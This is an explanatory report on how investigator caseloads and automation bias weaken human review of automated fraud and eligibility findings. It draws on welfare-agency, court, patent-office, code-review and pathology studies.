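# Human Review of Automated Findings Under Heavy Investigator Caseloads

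## What a reviewer of automated findings is supposed to do

In human review of automated findings, a person checks a computer system's conclusion about someone before an organisation acts on it. Benefit agencies use it when software flags a claimant as overpaid, insurers when software marks a claim as suspicious, and banks when a monitoring system raises an alert about a transaction. In child protection, a social worker may have to decide whether a family's high risk score is right. A police officer may have to decide whether a face that a recognition system matched to a photograph is the suspect's.

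An automated finding is a system's output that classifies a person, claim or transaction as fraudulent, ineligible, suspicious or at a given risk, and that leads to some action if it stands. The reviewer is the person who must confirm, change or reject the finding, such as an investigator, a caseworker, an insurer's claims doctor or a police officer. An investigator's caseload is the number of cases they have open at one time, and most investigators have many.

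Better detection tends to increase the review workload. Evermore and Parker (2026), in *State Approaches to Unemployment Insurance Program Integrity*, surveyed 34 US state unemployment agencies and found that manual review had become a bottleneck. The agencies now flag more claims before paying them, and staff must review those claims by hand. Several states warned that without enough staff, legitimate claimants wait longer for their money.

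### One finding, from match to appeal

A US state's unemployment agency compares its claimants with the National Directory of New Hires, a federal database. If the directory lists a woman drawing benefits as having just started a job, staff call the match a hit. *Federal Requirements to Protect Individual Rights in State Unemployment Compensation Overpayment Prevention* (US Department of Labor, 2015) tells state agencies what they must do next. The department still lists this guidance, also called *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-16*, as active, though in June 2026 the department told states to expect further directives on fraud (US Department of Labor, 2026).

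The hit proves little, because she may have lost the job after three days, or someone else may be working under her Social Security number. So the agency has to investigate by contacting her, telling her what the match showed, and giving her a reasonable time to answer. If her account conflicts with other information, staff must explain the conflict to her and let her rebut it. The agency may issue a determination, the official decision on whether it overpaid her, only after these steps.

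Her payments continue in the meantime, but the agency has little time to decide. The Department of Labor's question-and-answer supplement, *Federal Requirements to Protect Claimant Rights in State Unemployment Compensation Overpayment Prevention*, gives an example in which a hit arrives on the Tuesday of the fifth week of a claim. By the Friday of the sixth week, ten days later, the agency must either find her ineligible or pay her. If it hasn't decided by then, it must presume she is still eligible. This presumption, which protects her at this stage, is a default outcome, meaning what happens to a case if the reviewer finds no reason, or has no time, to object.

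If a claimant doesn't reply, the agency may stop her payments for failure to respond, provided it warned her first. It must not treat her silence as proof that it overpaid her for earlier weeks. But if the employer has supplied enough information to establish that there was an overpayment and how much it was, the state may issue a non-fraud determination with no further staff action. A claimant who has moved can therefore end up with a debt that no reviewer considered, provided the agency made a reasonable effort to find her.

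*Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) gives the usual definition of welfare fraud as intentional misrepresentation or omission to get benefits for which a person isn't eligible. Databases don't record what a claimant intended when filling in a form. Someone has to judge credibility and intent, so the Department of Labor requires agency staff to make every fraud determination. Gilman recounts that Michigan let a system accuse people without any human involvement, and an audit later found 93% of the accusations wrong.

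If the agency decides against a claimant, it sends her a written notice with the facts, the reasons, the legal basis, the possible penalties and how to appeal. It can then start recovering the money, often by deducting it from her current benefit. In a state that waives some debts, the agency must first decide any waiver request, but it doesn't have to wait for the appeal, a hearing before an impartial tribunal, unless state law requires it to. She may win the appeal after months of deductions, so review is the last point at which someone can stop a wrong finding before it costs her money.

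### What makes the check independent

The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, as published by the Department of Justice, bars agencies from cutting a federal benefit because of a computer match until they have independently verified the information. When the match concerns money, they must confirm the amount, whether the person had access to it for her own use, and when she had it. The data can be wrong on any of these points even when the computer has matched the right person. For example, a claimant's name may be on her mother's savings account even though she can't use the money herself.

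The Department of Labor sets a stricter test for unemployment benefits. Staff must verify a hit with a different source, such as the employer or the claimant, and a second database doesn't count. Even when the hit came from wage records the employer supplied, staff must contact the employer again, because those records may cover a whole quarter while the benefit is weekly. Someone who earned $3,000 in a quarter may have earned all of it before she claimed.

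The reviewer opens the file, consults a source that the system did not use, and hears from the person concerned. Opening the file can show that the software misread its records, but not that the records themselves are wrong. The person can supply facts that nobody recorded. In Britain, people who receive Carer's Allowance must care for a disabled person for at least 35 hours a week and earn less than a weekly limit. They may deduct certain costs from their earnings, including uniforms and a substitute carer's pay. The *Independent Review Carers Allowance Overpayments Report*, known as the Sayce review, points out that deducting these costs correctly may eliminate an apparent overpayment.

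Congress decided in 1990 that not every match needs verification. Ortiz (2022), in *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act*, quotes the House committee of that year insisting that nobody should lose a benefit over a "raw hit". But the 1990 amendment let an agency's Data Integrity Board, a panel of senior officials, waive verification for simple data on identity and benefit amounts when the board has high confidence in them. The Social Security Administration's *Interface Operations and Related Issues* (1997), a staff manual, applies the waiver to matches with three other federal agencies. If the data need no further work, the system automatically posts them, writes the notices and adjusts the payments.

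Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, go further and argue that operators should not be able to interfere with a system's output at all where it clearly outperforms people, because their changes make the results worse. That seems right for copying a pension amount from one agency's records to another's. The argument doesn't apply to deciding whether a claimant lied, and they too would leave matters of judgment and empathy to people.

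The Department of Labor encourages states to use fraud risk scoring and machine learning alongside cross-matching. Risk scores are harder to check than matches, because a match concerns a fact that an employer can confirm or deny. When a high score comes without reasons, the reviewer has to work out which fact would show it to be wrong.

The reviewer also needs the authority to reject a finding. Rubber-stamping means signing off a finding without any check that could have led to a different result, so an officer who reads a file for twenty minutes but has no authority to close the case is still rubber-stamping. Automation bias is a separate problem that can affect even a reviewer with full authority. It is the tendency to follow a system's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. One possible safeguard is a blind first judgement, in which the reviewer records a conclusion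 before seeing the system's finding.

### Counting right and wrong findings

Every finding that reaches a reviewer ends up in one of four places.

| | Reviewer confirms | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Finding is correct | Justified action | Missed case |
| Finding is wrong | Action against the wrong person, or for the wrong amount | Caught error |

"Correct" here has to mean correct in fact and in law, even if the agency's manual says something different. From 2015 to 2025, British officials used guidance on averaging carers' earnings that did not accurately reflect the law. A conscientious reviewer who followed it would have confirmed wrong findings. In *Unpaid carers impacted by unclear guidance to have debts cancelled*, the Department for Work and Pensions announced that it would re-examine more than 200,000 cases, and that around 25,000 carers could have their debts cut or refunded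 as a result. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee heard that it will take about two years to identify everyone affected, according to *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*.

Precision, written p, is the share of automated findings that are correct before anyone reviews them. The catch rate, c, is the share of wrong findings that review rejects. Suppose for simplicity that reviewers confirm every correct finding. Out of all findings, a share p is then correct and confirmed. A share 1 − p is wrong, and a fraction 1 − c of those slips through. Dividing the wrong findings that slip through by everything confirmed gives

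share of confirmed findings that are wrong = (1 − p)(1 − c) / [p + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

Reviewers who catch nine errors in ten can still approve many wrong findings if most of the system's findings are wrong. When 95% of the findings are correct, about 0.5% of those the reviewers approve will be wrong, assuming they approve every correct one. When only 25% are correct, the same catch rate leaves 23% of approved findings wrong.

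Organisations seldom know p or c. What they can easily count is the agreement rate, the share of findings that reviewers let stand, or its complement, the override rate. Under the same assumption the override rate equals (1 − p) × c. That is one equation with two unknowns, so a single agreement rate fits very different situations. Here are four ways for 1,000 findings to produce a rate of 95%:

| Precision | Catch rate | Findings confirmed | Wrong among those confirmed |
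|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100% | 950 | 0 |
| 90% | 50% | 950 | 50 (5%) |
| 80% | 25% | 950 | 150 (16%) |
| 50% | 10% | 950 | 450 (47%) |

The top row is perfect review of a good system. The bottom row is close to no review of a bad one.

A reviewer who approves every finding will have a 100% approval rate, which might make a manager curious. But a reviewer who rejects every twentieth finding without reading any of them will have a 95% approval rate. If 95% of the system's findings are correct, about 5% of those this reviewer confirms will be wrong, the same share as without review, and nearly all the rejected findings will have been correct.

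To tell these situations apart, somebody has to learn the right answer for at least some cases. An auditor can reinvestigate a sample from scratch, or managers can add seeded cases to the queue, which are cases whose correct answers they already know. Comparing agreement rates over time isn't enough. A rise from 85% to 95% might mean that engineers improved the system, but it might equally come from review drift, a change in how thoroughly reviewers check while the written procedure stays the same.

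### Confirming, dismissing and never arriving

When reviewers confirm findings without checking them, c falls to zero and the formula reduces to 1 − p. The organisation then adopts every error the system makes, each signed off by a reviewer.

Dismissing alerts without checking them is the opposite mistake, and it is more tempting when most alerts are false. For example, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) receives alerts when tax records suggest that someone claiming Carer's Allowance may have earned too much. According to the National Audit Office's *Carer's Allowance* (2024), staff investigated 50,000 of these cases in 2022-23, and 12,600 of them, or 25%, led to an overpayment that the department detected or prevented. These figures are not evidence that staff dismissed alerts unread. But a reviewer who dismissed every alert would have agreed with the investigators' results in three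 out of four cases. Measured against those results, the reviewer's catch rate, meaning the share of wrong alerts rejected, would have been 100%. The reviewer would also have dismissed all 12,600 real cases, so a catch rate means little without the share of correct findings that the reviewer accepts.

The 25% figure only roughly approximates precision. It is valuable because it comes from working benefit investigators, but the Sayce review found that the department's algorithm selected the most promising-looking alerts, so the rest would probably have yielded less. Some of the overpayments investigators found were also based on the faulty guidance about averaging.

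Reviewers never reach some findings. The National Audit Office reported that DWP investigated 47% of available cases in 2022-23. An agreement rate doesn't count unreviewed cases, and their effect depends on the default outcome. If a bank freezes an account until someone clears the alert, an unreviewed alert has the same effect as a confirmed one, whereas an alert that lapses without review is in effect dismissed.

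When an alert about a carer lapsed, the allowance kept coming, which often left the carer worse off. A carer who earns a penny over the limit loses the entire allowance for that week, so a debt that an early phone call could have stopped at one or two weeks kept growing. The Sayce review found that the department met its financial targets by investigating only half the alerts, while many debts mounted. In 2023-24 officials identified 3,386 new overpayments of more than £3,000 each.

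The volume of alerts explains part of this. Civil Service World's *DWP flags 15,000 carer's allowance overpayments in six months* reported 1.13 million alerts in the 2024-25 financial year up to the end of October. Many needed no investigation, and staff had so far investigated 34,000. The department has since committed to checking every alert. The BBC's *Extra staff to check Carer's Allowance overpayments* reported that 20 more people would join a team of just over 70 so that it could check all of the alerts instead of half. If the number of alerts holds steady, each person on the larger team will have over 50% more to check.

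## How caseload sets the time for each check, and what less time does to correction

A team can check every finding only if it has enough hours. An invented agency has ten investigators, each with 30 usable hours a week after meetings, training and leave. Its software sends them 600 findings a week, which allows 30 minutes for each. A full check, in which the investigator reads the file, contacts the employer and hears from the claimant, takes two hours. The team can therefore fully check 150 findings a week, a quarter of what arrives, and would need 40 investigators to fully check all 600.

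Suppose 80% of the findings are correct, so 120 of the 600 are wrong. Assume that a two-hour check catches 75% of the wrong ones, that a 30-minute check catches 20%, and that investigators confirm every correct finding. Investigators would then confirm 30 wrong findings if they had two hours for each check, and 96 if they had 30 minutes. The share of confirmed findings that are wrong rises from about 6% to about 17%. The agreement rate also rises, from 85% to 96%, and a manager could easily mistake that for an improvement in the software.

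The team could instead keep the two-hour check and leave 450 findings unopened. The result then depends on the default outcome. If the investigators pick their 150 at random, the choices look like this:

| How the team works | Wrong findings that take effect | Correct findings that take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours on all 600 (needs 40 investigators) | 30 | 480 |
| 30 minutes on all 600 | 96 | 480 |
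| Two hours on 150, and the rest take effect unreviewed | about 98 | 480 |
| Two hours on 150, and the rest lapse | about 8 | 120 |

If unreviewed findings take effect, short checks on every finding let through almost as many wrong findings as full checks on a quarter of them. The results are close because of the assumed catch rates. If an investigator were equally likely to spot an error in any minute of a check, a 75% catch rate at two hours would imply 29% at 30 minutes, and short checks would do better. But if only the employer's reply can expose the error, a 30-minute check of the file catches nothing, and the team should do as many full checks as it can. No way of dividing 300 hours would catch as many errors as 1,200 hours of checks, but the agency could also send its investigators fewer findings by raising the threshold for a flag or selecting the riskiest cases.

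### Why a big caseload doesn't always mean short checks

An investigator's caseload depends on how long cases stay open as well as on how many arrive. Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues named after John Little, connects the two:

open cases = arrivals per week × average weeks open

Each investigator in the example receives 60 findings a week. If a case stays open for four weeks, mostly while the investigator waits for replies, the caseload is 60 × 4 = 240. If employers answer more slowly and cases stay open for eight weeks, the caseload doubles to 480, but the investigator still has 30 minutes for each finding. A manager therefore can't tell from the caseload alone how long a check can last, and should divide the hours available each week by the number of findings that arrive.

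The law describes long-run averages and assumes that the team closes cases as fast as they come in. An investigator who insists on two hours per case closes 15 a week and adds 45 to her backlog. After ten weeks the backlog has grown by 450, and a new case will wait 30 weeks if she takes cases in order. US unemployment agencies can't let new-hire matches wait that long, because they may have only ten days to decide.

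The two-hour figure is invented, but British benefit staff seem to spend about that long on each alert. If the Carer's Allowance team of about 70 did all 34,000 of its 2024 investigations itself, each person handled about 16 alerts a week, which leaves a little under two hours per alert in a 30-hour week.

### Medicare's claims and Michigan's backlog

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, receives far more claims than its staff can read. According to FedScoop's *With AI assist, CMS has ‘longer leash’ to fight fraud now*, Medicare's anti-fraud centre has roughly 500 staff and is responsible for 4 to 5 million claims a day. That is 8,000 to 10,000 claims per person each day, or about three seconds per claim over eight hours. The centre runs about 250 models a day to flag suspicious claims, and its acting director, Jeneen Iwugo, says her team takes a second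 look where the risk is greatest.

These figures count claims received, so they don't show how many flags each person has to review, but they do show that almost all of the human attention goes to what the software selects. The centre set up a "war room" for its highest-risk cases in early 2025, where lawyers, inspectors and other staff meet for three hours twice a week and decide on the spot which payments to stop. Iwugo credits it with saving almost $2 billion in less than a year. That sum is the money the centre held back, so it would include any payments stopped by mistake.

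Reviewers at Michigan's unemployment agency fell far behind on fraud investigations. *Unemployment agency undercalculated penalties for fraud*, an article from Michigan Capitol Confidential, a free-market think tank's news service, gives the main counts from a December 2023 audit by the Michigan Office of the Auditor General. The agency recorded 2.1 million fraud investigations between January 2020 and 8 December 2022, and had closed 72.7% of them by the end of that period, partly through automatic rules in its software. That would leave about 573,000 open, but the article also gives the number of open cases as approximately 800,000.

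The two counts don't match. The larger one may include investigations that began before 2020, but that is a guess. The backlog was probably between 570,000 and 800,000 cases. The agency hadn't made payments on nearly 80% of the open cases. That was the right result for impostors using stolen identities, but genuine claimants in this group went without benefits until somebody opened their files.

The agency had also temporarily reassigned its investigations staff during the pandemic to speed up payments, according to an earlier audit reported by WXYZ, a Detroit television station. State senator Aric Nesbitt put their number at 76 in *Nesbitt statement on UIA audit*. If all 76 had returned to the backlog at the end of 2022, each would have had 7,500 to 10,500 open cases. At two hours a case, clearing them would have taken about a decade or more, even if no new ones arrived.

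The auditors' samples suggest that many investigations were not thorough. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that in 70% of the sampled cases, investigators didn't try to find out who had submitted the fraudulent claim. This is direct evidence about investigators, but it can't isolate the effect of workload, because the agency also had faulty software, a wave of organised fraud and pressure to pay people quickly. Isolating that effect requires reviewers whose workload changed for reasons unrelated to their cases. The best examples come from courts and the patent office.

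### Overloaded appeals courts reversed fewer judgments

An appeals judge reviews a trial judge's ruling roughly as an investigator reviews a finding, and can uphold or reverse it. American judges had long suspected that heavy dockets made them more deferential. Reversal rates had fallen for decades as appeals increased, but the additional appeals may have been weaker. Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, found a way to separate the two explanations.

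In February 2002 the US attorney general promised to clear a backlog of some 56,000 deportation cases, and the Justice Department's immigration appeals board soon extended a faster procedure to most of its work. Tens of thousands of people then took their cases to the federal appeals courts. Most of the new appeals went to the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. Filings in each rose by more than 40%, while Congress added no judgeships.

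Huang set the immigration cases aside and looked at civil appeals, such as disputes over contracts, copyright and employment. These appeals came from the district courts, which the immigration cases bypassed. The surge therefore couldn't have changed how trial judges handled civil cases, and the most plausible way for it to affect the appeals was by using up the appeals courts' time.

Three years into the surge, the reversal rate in civil appeals was about 4 percentage points lower in each of the two courts than Huang estimates it would have been without the surge. He counted partial reversals and cases sent back to the trial court as reversals. From 1999 to 2001, the Second Circuit had reversed about 10% of civil appeals and the Ninth about 13%, so this was a drop of roughly a third. Rates in the nine comparison circuits stayed fairly flat.

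Huang then left out cases in which a party had no lawyer, since court staff handle those differently. He also left out cases involving the federal government, because the immigration surge had kept many of its lawyers busy. The drop remained, at an estimated 3.6 to 6.7 points.

The Second Circuit provided another test. Judges began leaving in 1996, the Senate stalled on replacing them, and by early 1998 five of the court's 13 seats were empty. Reversals fell, then rebounded when the Senate filled four of the seats in the second half of that year. A change in the court's politics is an unlikely explanation. Most of the judges who left were Republican appointees and a Democratic president appointed all the new ones, so the court moved in the same political direction both times, while reversals fell and then rose. The legal standards for reversing a judgment also probably didn't tighten and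 then loosen within two years.

The override rate fell, with no sign that trial judges had become more accurate. But Huang couldn't tell whether the missing reversals would have been right. An appeals court's main advantage over a trial judge is more time to think, and he accepts that a court without that time may be wise to defer more often.

An investigator with no time to phone the employer is in a similar position. If she has only the same file the software read, confirming the finding may well be her best guess, but she is still rubber-stamping it.

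Hardly anyone seems to have noticed the change in the courts. Civil litigants kept filing appeals at about the same pace, even though their chances of success had worsened. Huang found the change only because he had an unusual natural experiment. He cautions that a similar rise in cases elsewhere might have a larger or smaller effect. His data also don't identify individual judges. Tired judges may have read less closely, but the courts may equally have relied more on law clerks or put off harder cases.

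### Patent examiners with less time granted more patents

Patent examiners decide whether an invention is new enough to deserve a patent. The US Patent Office sets an expected number of hours for each application, which shrinks by about 10% to 15% with each promotion. An examiner of artificial intelligence inventions gets 45.1 hours per application at pay grade 7 and 23.4 at grade 14. For the simplest mechanical tools, the allowance falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2 between the same grades.

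*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) used these promotions to measure the effect of less review time. The study covered 1.4 million applications, decided by about 9,000 examiners between 2002 and 2012, and compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion. Supervisors mostly assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners shouldn't have received better ones.

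Grant rates rose with each promotion. Examiners at grade 14 had about half as much time per application as they had at grade 7, and their grant rate was 9 to 19 percentage points higher, depending on what the researchers controlled for. That is a large increase, given that the office granted 68% of applications overall. Frakes and Wasserman calculate that the overall rate would fall by about 14 points if every examiner had as much time per application as a grade 7 examiner.

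Examiners also appear to have searched less. Every patent lists earlier inventions and publications, some that the applicant disclosed and some that the examiner found. The examiner's share of that list, which averages about 55%, fell by 4 percentage points between grades 7 and 14. The measure is crude, partly because it covers only applications that the examiner granted.

The pattern of rejections also fits a shortage of time. An examiner can reject an application because a single earlier publication already describes the invention, or because several publications taken together would have made it obvious. Obviousness takes longer to establish, and it made up a smaller share of rejections as examiners rose through the grades. Rejections because the invention wasn't useful, or wasn't the kind of thing that can be patented, require no search of earlier work, and they didn't decline.

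Senior examiners can also sign off their own decisions, so they may have become careless after promotion. But Frakes and Wasserman point out that grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, which bring no formal reduction in supervision. When examiners stayed at one grade for several years, their grant rates eventually drifted back down, then jumped at the next promotion. Growing carelessness would be expected to raise the rates between promotions. It seems more likely that examiners learned to find good reasons for rejection in the time they had, then lost some of that time when promoted. The study can't rule out that supervisors informally relaxed their checks with each promotion.

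Higher grant rates don't prove that the extra patents were mistakes. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time get the answer right on average. They also find that owners were less likely to keep paying to renew patents granted by examiners at the higher grades. *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman 2020) comes closer to counting errors by using two indicators of whether a drug patent is legally valid.

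The study focused mainly on secondary patents, which cover a side feature of a drug, such as how the patient takes it. After an examiner was promoted, the secondary patents they issued were 10 percentage points less likely to be valid, and this likelihood took about a year to recover. Patents on active ingredients showed no such drop. An examiner can search for a chemical structure quickly, but judging whether a new way of taking a known drug is obvious takes a wider search and more thought.

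In 2010 the Patent Office gave every examiner, whatever their grade, two more hours per application, and the validity of secondary patents rose. Because the extra hours didn't depend on promotion, a change in supervision or seniority is a much less likely explanation for the rise. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that 50% more time would cut the share of invalid secondary drug patents by 10 percentage points, and that the gains from cheaper drugs and fewer lawsuits would greatly exceed the cost of the hours.

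If the same holds for automated findings, short review times will do the most harm where findings are hardest to check. An investigator can often settle a match with a new employer in one phone call. A high fraud score without reasons is more like a secondary patent, because the investigator has to work out what would disprove it before looking for it.

### Why the default outcome wins

Overloaded judges let more rulings stand and hurried examiners granted more patents, which in both cases is the result that follows when nobody objects.

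Patent law requires the patent office to presume that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who can't state a ground for rejection has to grant it. Appeals judges have more freedom, but reversing still tends to take longer than affirming. Ruggero Aldisert, an appeals judge, warned that courts might affirm some cases because a reversal would need a researched opinion that takes a lot of time to write. A busy court can also dismiss an argument because the lawyer failed to raise it properly at trial. This usually leaves the original ruling in place, since the losing side has to raise errors.

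If reviewers never reject a correct finding, the override rate is (1 − p) × c, where p is the software's precision and c is the catch rate, which depends on time. A reviewer with no time catches nothing, so the override rate approaches zero as the time per finding shrinks, whatever the software's precision. Reviewers will then agree with a system that is wrong half the time nearly as often as with one that is wrong one time in twenty, and almost every case will end in the default outcome.

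Less time per check doesn't always hurt the person under suspicion. At the US health insurer Cigna, where doctors reportedly signed denials in batches, a patient's claim failed if nobody examined the finding. But payments continued when a new-hire match was left undecided or a Carer's Allowance alert was left unopened. Where confirming a finding takes more work than dropping it, as it can when the investigator has to write a reasoned notice, heavier caseloads should lead to fewer confirmed findings, and the main harm will be real overpayments that nobody stops.

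The judges in the court studies were reviewing other judges, and the examiners in the patent studies were reviewing applications by inventors and their lawyers, so neither group was reviewing the work of an algorithm. A reviewer might trust a computer more or less than a colleague, and either would change how much a shortage of time matters. Judges and examiners are also highly trained. They may keep checking under pressure that would overwhelm a newly hired caseworker, or they may cut corners in more sophisticated ways.

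### Twice as much code per reviewer, with no rise in merges or reverts

People at software companies now review large amounts of machine output. A programmer who wants to change a product submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of edits. A colleague normally reviews it, and if they find no problems, someone merges it into the product. If the change causes trouble later, someone can revert it.

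*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, each active developer was submitting about twice as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled roughly 90% of all pull requests as AI-authored. Total pull requests had grown 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

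The merge rate, the usual measure of how much reviewers let through, fell from 91% to 85% after the company doubled their workload. He and colleagues call this essentially flat. If less time weakens correction, the rate should have risen. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change also declined slightly, so neither measure shows harm from the heavier workload.

What reviewers did with each pull request had changed a great deal, however:

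| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept writing comments in about three reviews a month while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled, accounting for almost all the additional reviews. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, but the record would look the same if they had stopped reading it.

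The merge rate measures how often reviewers agree to a change, so better code can hide a decline in reviewing. At this company, it is just as plausible that automated reviewers took over much of the work and developers fixed their mistakes before a human looked at the code. He et al. acknowledge that the merge rate reveals little about quality once review becomes lenient or automated.

Reverts are better evidence, because they depend on what happens after the merge. If careless approvals had let in many serious faults, developers should have been undoing more of their changes and rushing to fix what they had just released. But they were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next 7 or 14 days. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It can't exclude faults that take longer to appear, or code that works today but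 will be hard to maintain in two years. It also can't show whether the old, more thorough human reviews had been preventing many serious faults.

Flat numbers of this kind should reassure benefit agencies even less. Users complain when software breaks, but a claimant may not realise that a debt was wrongly calculated, and may pay it off without appealing.

The company's reviewers don't seem to have been especially lenient with AI-authored code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, AI-authored ones were about as likely as others to get a human review. After the mandate, they also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge. Human review became thinner across the company as volume grew, which suggests workload was a more likely cause than blind trust in AI. Late in the period,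 the company also began letting automated systems approve some changes without requiring human approval.

Evidence from other code repositories is mixed. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI received a formal human review. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very prolific contributors account for it. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), agent-written code was reviewed by humans less often than human-written code, but the practice was becoming more common. Among projects that merged some code without review, 69% of agent-written changes to tests were merged unreviewed, compared with 25% of bug fixes, so these teams seem to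 have saved their reviewers for the changes they thought riskier.

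## Why reviewers agree with a machine's finding, and when workload makes it worse

Automation bias can lead an investigator to accept the software's wrong finding over her own evidence, even when she has two free hours and could call the claimant. Researchers first studied this bias in aviation and later in medicine, so most of the evidence comes from pilots, doctors and laboratory volunteers, and very little from investigators.

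Several habits of mind can lead a reviewer to the same wrong signature, and a heavy workload probably doesn't affect them equally.

### Anchoring, one-sided searching and withdrawn attention

People who have just seen a number tend to stay close to it, even when they have good reason to move away. Psychologists call this anchoring. Suppose an investigator working only from pay slips would estimate an overpayment at £400, but the software has already put it at £1,200. Researchers who study advice often describe the final estimate as a weighted average:

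final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × system's estimate

The weight w that an investigator gives the system's figure ranges from 0, if she ignores it, to 1, if she adopts it. With a weight of 0.5 she would settle on £800, twice what the pay slips support. Averaging the two estimates is sensible when they are independent and about equally good, but not when the software has misread the same pay slips.

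An anchored estimate doesn't always change what happens to the claimant. Seeing the software's figure might raise a reviewer's estimate of an overpayment from £400 to £800. If the agency opens a fraud interview only for overpayments above £1,000, the increase makes no difference, but if the limit is £750, it leads to an interview.

A finding can also influence what evidence a reviewer looks for, a form of confirmation bias. Suppose the software flags a man for having an undeclared job. The investigator checks his bank statements for wages, sees £150 arriving most Fridays, and stops there. The money is from his brother, who is repaying a loan, but she never asked who sent it. She can make this mistake even if she spends an hour on the file and writes careful notes.

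Researchers use the word complacency for a reviewer who stops looking hard because the system is usually right. There is some sense in doing so. If a full check takes t hours, p is the system's precision and c is the catch rate, then on average

hours of checking per caught error = t / [(1 − p) × c]

If a check takes two hours and catches 75% of wrong findings, an investigator reviewing a system that is correct 80% of the time catches an average of one error for every 13 hours of checking. At 95% accuracy, it takes 53 hours to catch one, and at 99% it takes 267, or almost nine weeks at 30 usable hours a week. An investigator reviewing a highly accurate system can therefore check every case properly for two months without catching an error, while the queue grows.

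Extra work should reduce attention most, because a busy investigator can shift attention from one task to another. More time might do little to correct a one-sided search, since the investigator could spend it looking for more evidence on the same side.

### Missed failures in a flight simulator

The classic evidence that workload matters comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). In two experiments, 40 people ran a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the subjects were supposed to catch.

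For some subjects, the routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, subjects whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures. But when watching the systems was their only task, subjects detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability.

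People neglected the monitoring when they also had to fly, and when the automation gave them no reason to change how closely they watched it, so boredom alone can't explain the missed failures.

An investigator with 240 open cases also divides her attention between new findings, replies from employers and calls from claimants. But the comparison is limited, because the simulator subjects had to notice that an alarm hadn't sounded, whereas a reviewer has to decide whether the finding in front of her is wrong. Doing several tasks at once also differs from doing the same task 60 times a week.

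*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier research, attributes both kinds of mistake to attention, and finds that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Experts are susceptible as well as beginners, simple practice doesn't cure complacency, and training or instructions can't prevent automation bias. If an agency has had a run of bad approvals, a memo about vigilance probably won't help much. A second signature may not help much either, because the review found that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals.

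### Pathologists against a ten-second countdown

The simulator experiments varied the number of tasks, while *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) varied the time available and tested professionals on a task from their own field.

Pathologists often have to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. If the percentage is too low, a genetic test on the sample may miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Counting the cells takes too long for routine work, so pathologists usually judge by eye, and their estimates often differ.

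The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of pathology staff. Just over half had more than 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage in 20 images without help, then estimated it again for the same images at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. The AI was a working system, so the researchers didn't have to invent its mistakes. Its estimates were very accurate for about half of the images and substantially wrong for the rest.

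The AI reduced the typical error in the estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a countdown.

Rosbach and colleagues then looked for cases in which the AI had turned a right answer into a wrong one. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one common method of DNA sequencing. Pathologists switched to the AI's side of that line 67 times. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and introduced one in the other 38.

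| Estimates made with the AI | No time limit | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers overturned by wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned answers | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Average reliance on the AI (0 = ignored, 1 = adopted) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Automation bias occurred in about 7% of estimates whether or not pathologists were under time pressure, which is within the 6% to 11% range that earlier studies found in other medical specialties. The 7% is a share of all estimates made with the AI, including those where the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. The rate must have been higher among cases where the pathologist was initially right and the AI was wrong.

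The counts of 19 reversals with the countdown and 19 without it are too small to rule out a moderate effect, such as a one-third increase in the true rate. Some of the 38 reversals may also be ordinary inconsistency, since pathologists don't always give the same answer when they judge the same image twice, even without AI.

The overturned answers were about eight points further from the truth when the countdown was running. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but they support this only with descriptive figures. Individual errors also varied so much that an eight-point gap between two groups of 19 could be due to chance.

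The evidence for the rise in reliance is firmer, because it draws on nearly all the estimates and the rise is statistically significant (p = 0.017), but the rise isn't large. In the overpayment example, an investigator who moved 48% of the way from £400 to £1,200 would arrive at £784, while one who moved 54% would arrive at £832. That difference would slightly change the size of the debt for most claimants, but for a claimant near a threshold it could determine whether there is a fraud interview.

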